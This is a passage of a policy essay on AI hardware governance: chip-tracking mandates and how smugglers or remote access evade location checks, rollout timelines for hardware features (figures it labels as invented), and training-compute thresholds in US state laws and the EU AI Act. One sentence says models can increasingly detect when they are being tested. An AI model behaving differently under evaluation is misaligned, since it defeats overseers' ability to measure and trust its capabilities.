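The chip industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, called chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports a different account from Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could of course do it. Nvidia's own software now supports his account.

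However, a smuggler who has a chip in a private network can choose not to run the software check. The missing answers would show that something is wrong, but not where the chip is. A chip could be designed not to work until it passed a check, but Huizenga's text specifically says it doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch. A location check also can't detect remote access, since a GPU in Malaysia has the same response time whether a Malaysian or a Chinese lab rents it.

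### How long a hardware feature takes to spread

Some features require a new chip design. If a chip has a suitable key, firmware can add location checks, report what the chip is doing and confirm that its software is genuine. But designers have to build in the protected key itself, sensors that detect tampering inside the die, and counters of computing work that the owner can't reset. Limiting how many chips can work together may also require hardware changes, depending on how the connections between them work.

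A hardware feature has to enter the design before RTL freeze. Suppose the freeze comes 6 months before tape-out, followed by 6 months of fabrication and packaging, 6 of bring-up and 9 to reach volume. These are the invented figures used earlier for a typical chip, with an added guess for the freeze. A feature that just makes the freeze then reaches volume after

6 + 6 + 6 + 9 = 27 months

If it just misses a design freeze and the company freezes a new design every year, it takes 39 months. Jalapeño's schedule suggests that these figures aren't pessimistic, since it runs 25 months from tape-out to most of the volume, not counting the time before tape-out.

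Old chips without the feature remain in use after that. If the number of chips in use grows by a factor of g each year and owners retire a share d of the old ones, the share with the feature after t years is

share = 1 − ((1 − d)/g)^t

because the old chips shrink to (1 − d)^t of their original number while the total grows to g^t. With g = 1.5 and d = 0.15, the feature reaches half of all chips after 1.2 years and 90% after 4.1. The table adds this to the time needed to reach volume. It assumes that every new chip has the feature from then on, which is generous when there are many designers.

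| Case (invented figures) | Years to volume | Years to half of chips in use | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature just makes the RTL freeze | 2.3 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| Feature misses it and waits for the next design | 3.3 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Same, after a year of rule-making | 4.3 | 5.5 | 8.3 |

In the last case, if Congress passed a requirement this month, most chips would have the feature around the middle of 2032. Measuring computing power instead of counting chips gives an earlier date, because new chips are faster. If total computing power triples each year, chips with the feature will provide half of it about seven months after their volume production begins.

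Faster design helps only a little. A company that freezes a new design every nine months instead of every twelve shortens the wait after a missed freeze by at most three months, and doesn't shorten the 27 months that follow. Governments could save more time by publishing a specification early, so that designers can include the feature before it becomes compulsory. They could also ask for features that can be added after the RTL is finished, such as tamper-evident seals on boards and racks.

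### Thresholds on training compute

Chip controls affect what chips a lab can get. Other laws use compute, measured as the number of operations used to train a model, to determine which developers must follow safety rules.

| Law | Training compute | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
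| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Same revenue threshold |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 operations | The Commission can add models below the line, and developers can contest their inclusion |

The EU also uses 10^23 operations as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold, so a developer can't stay below it by classifying part of the training as something else.

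These laws count a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, whereas TPP weights operations by their bit length. A lab that trains with shorter numbers therefore needs less hardware to perform the same number of operations as counted by law. This inconsistency is small for now but will matter more as custom chips like Jalapeño specialise in 4-bit arithmetic.

The thresholds have a bigger problem, which is that very capable models can stay below them. Kaplan's disclosure that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations means that most of those models aren't "frontier models" under California's definition. DeepSeek V3 was below even the EU's line. It used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard estimate gives

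6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

California's law may still apply to Anthropic as a company, because a developer that has trained, or begun to train, even one model above 10^26 operations counts as a frontier developer. The revenue test only narrows that group, so a company with $100 billion in revenue and no model above the threshold would not be covered.

The gap will widen if methods keep improving. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, which is only a guess, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 3.3 × 10^25 next year and fall below the EU's threshold after 2.1 years.

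Lennart Heim, one of Sastry's co-authors, has defended thresholds by arguing that training compute should serve as a first filter. It identifies models that deserve a closer look, and officials then use tests and other evidence to decide what the developer must do. Compute suits this role because developers know it before training starts, it is cheap to measure, and a compute threshold exempts small companies that couldn't build a dangerous model. The filter can also change over time, since California's technology department has to review the definitions every year and the European Commission can amend its threshold.

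Supporters of chip controls can also argue that efficient methods help the leading labs. A lab with ten times as many chips can use the same discovery to train a better model or run ten times as many AI researchers. So a small lab may reach last year's frontier with relatively little compute, while the newest dangers still appear first at the labs with the most compute. This is a good argument for controlling chips and monitoring the biggest labs, but a weaker one for a fixed threshold of operations per model, since Anthropic is one of the biggest labs and mostly stayed under the threshold.

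Lowering the threshold to 10^25 everywhere would cover more of today's models, but it would also cover models that are no longer remarkable. The problem would return in a few years, and the alternatives also have gaps.

A revenue threshold is easy to audit and picks out companies that can afford to comply. Used alone, it would miss a well-funded lab that sells nothing and include a company whose revenue comes from outside AI. A capability threshold is closest to what regulators care about, and developers already use such thresholds in their safety policies. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it, the tests are imperfect, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

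A threshold on a lab's total research compute looks more promising than any of these as a way to choose which companies to regulate. Final training runs use only a small part of that compute, so a lab couldn't get under the threshold by making them more efficient. Regulators could also check a lab's figure against its chip deliveries, leases and electricity use, although they would have to trust its records of how it split compute between research and customers. Capability tests could then show which of the lab's models need precautions, including unreleased ones.
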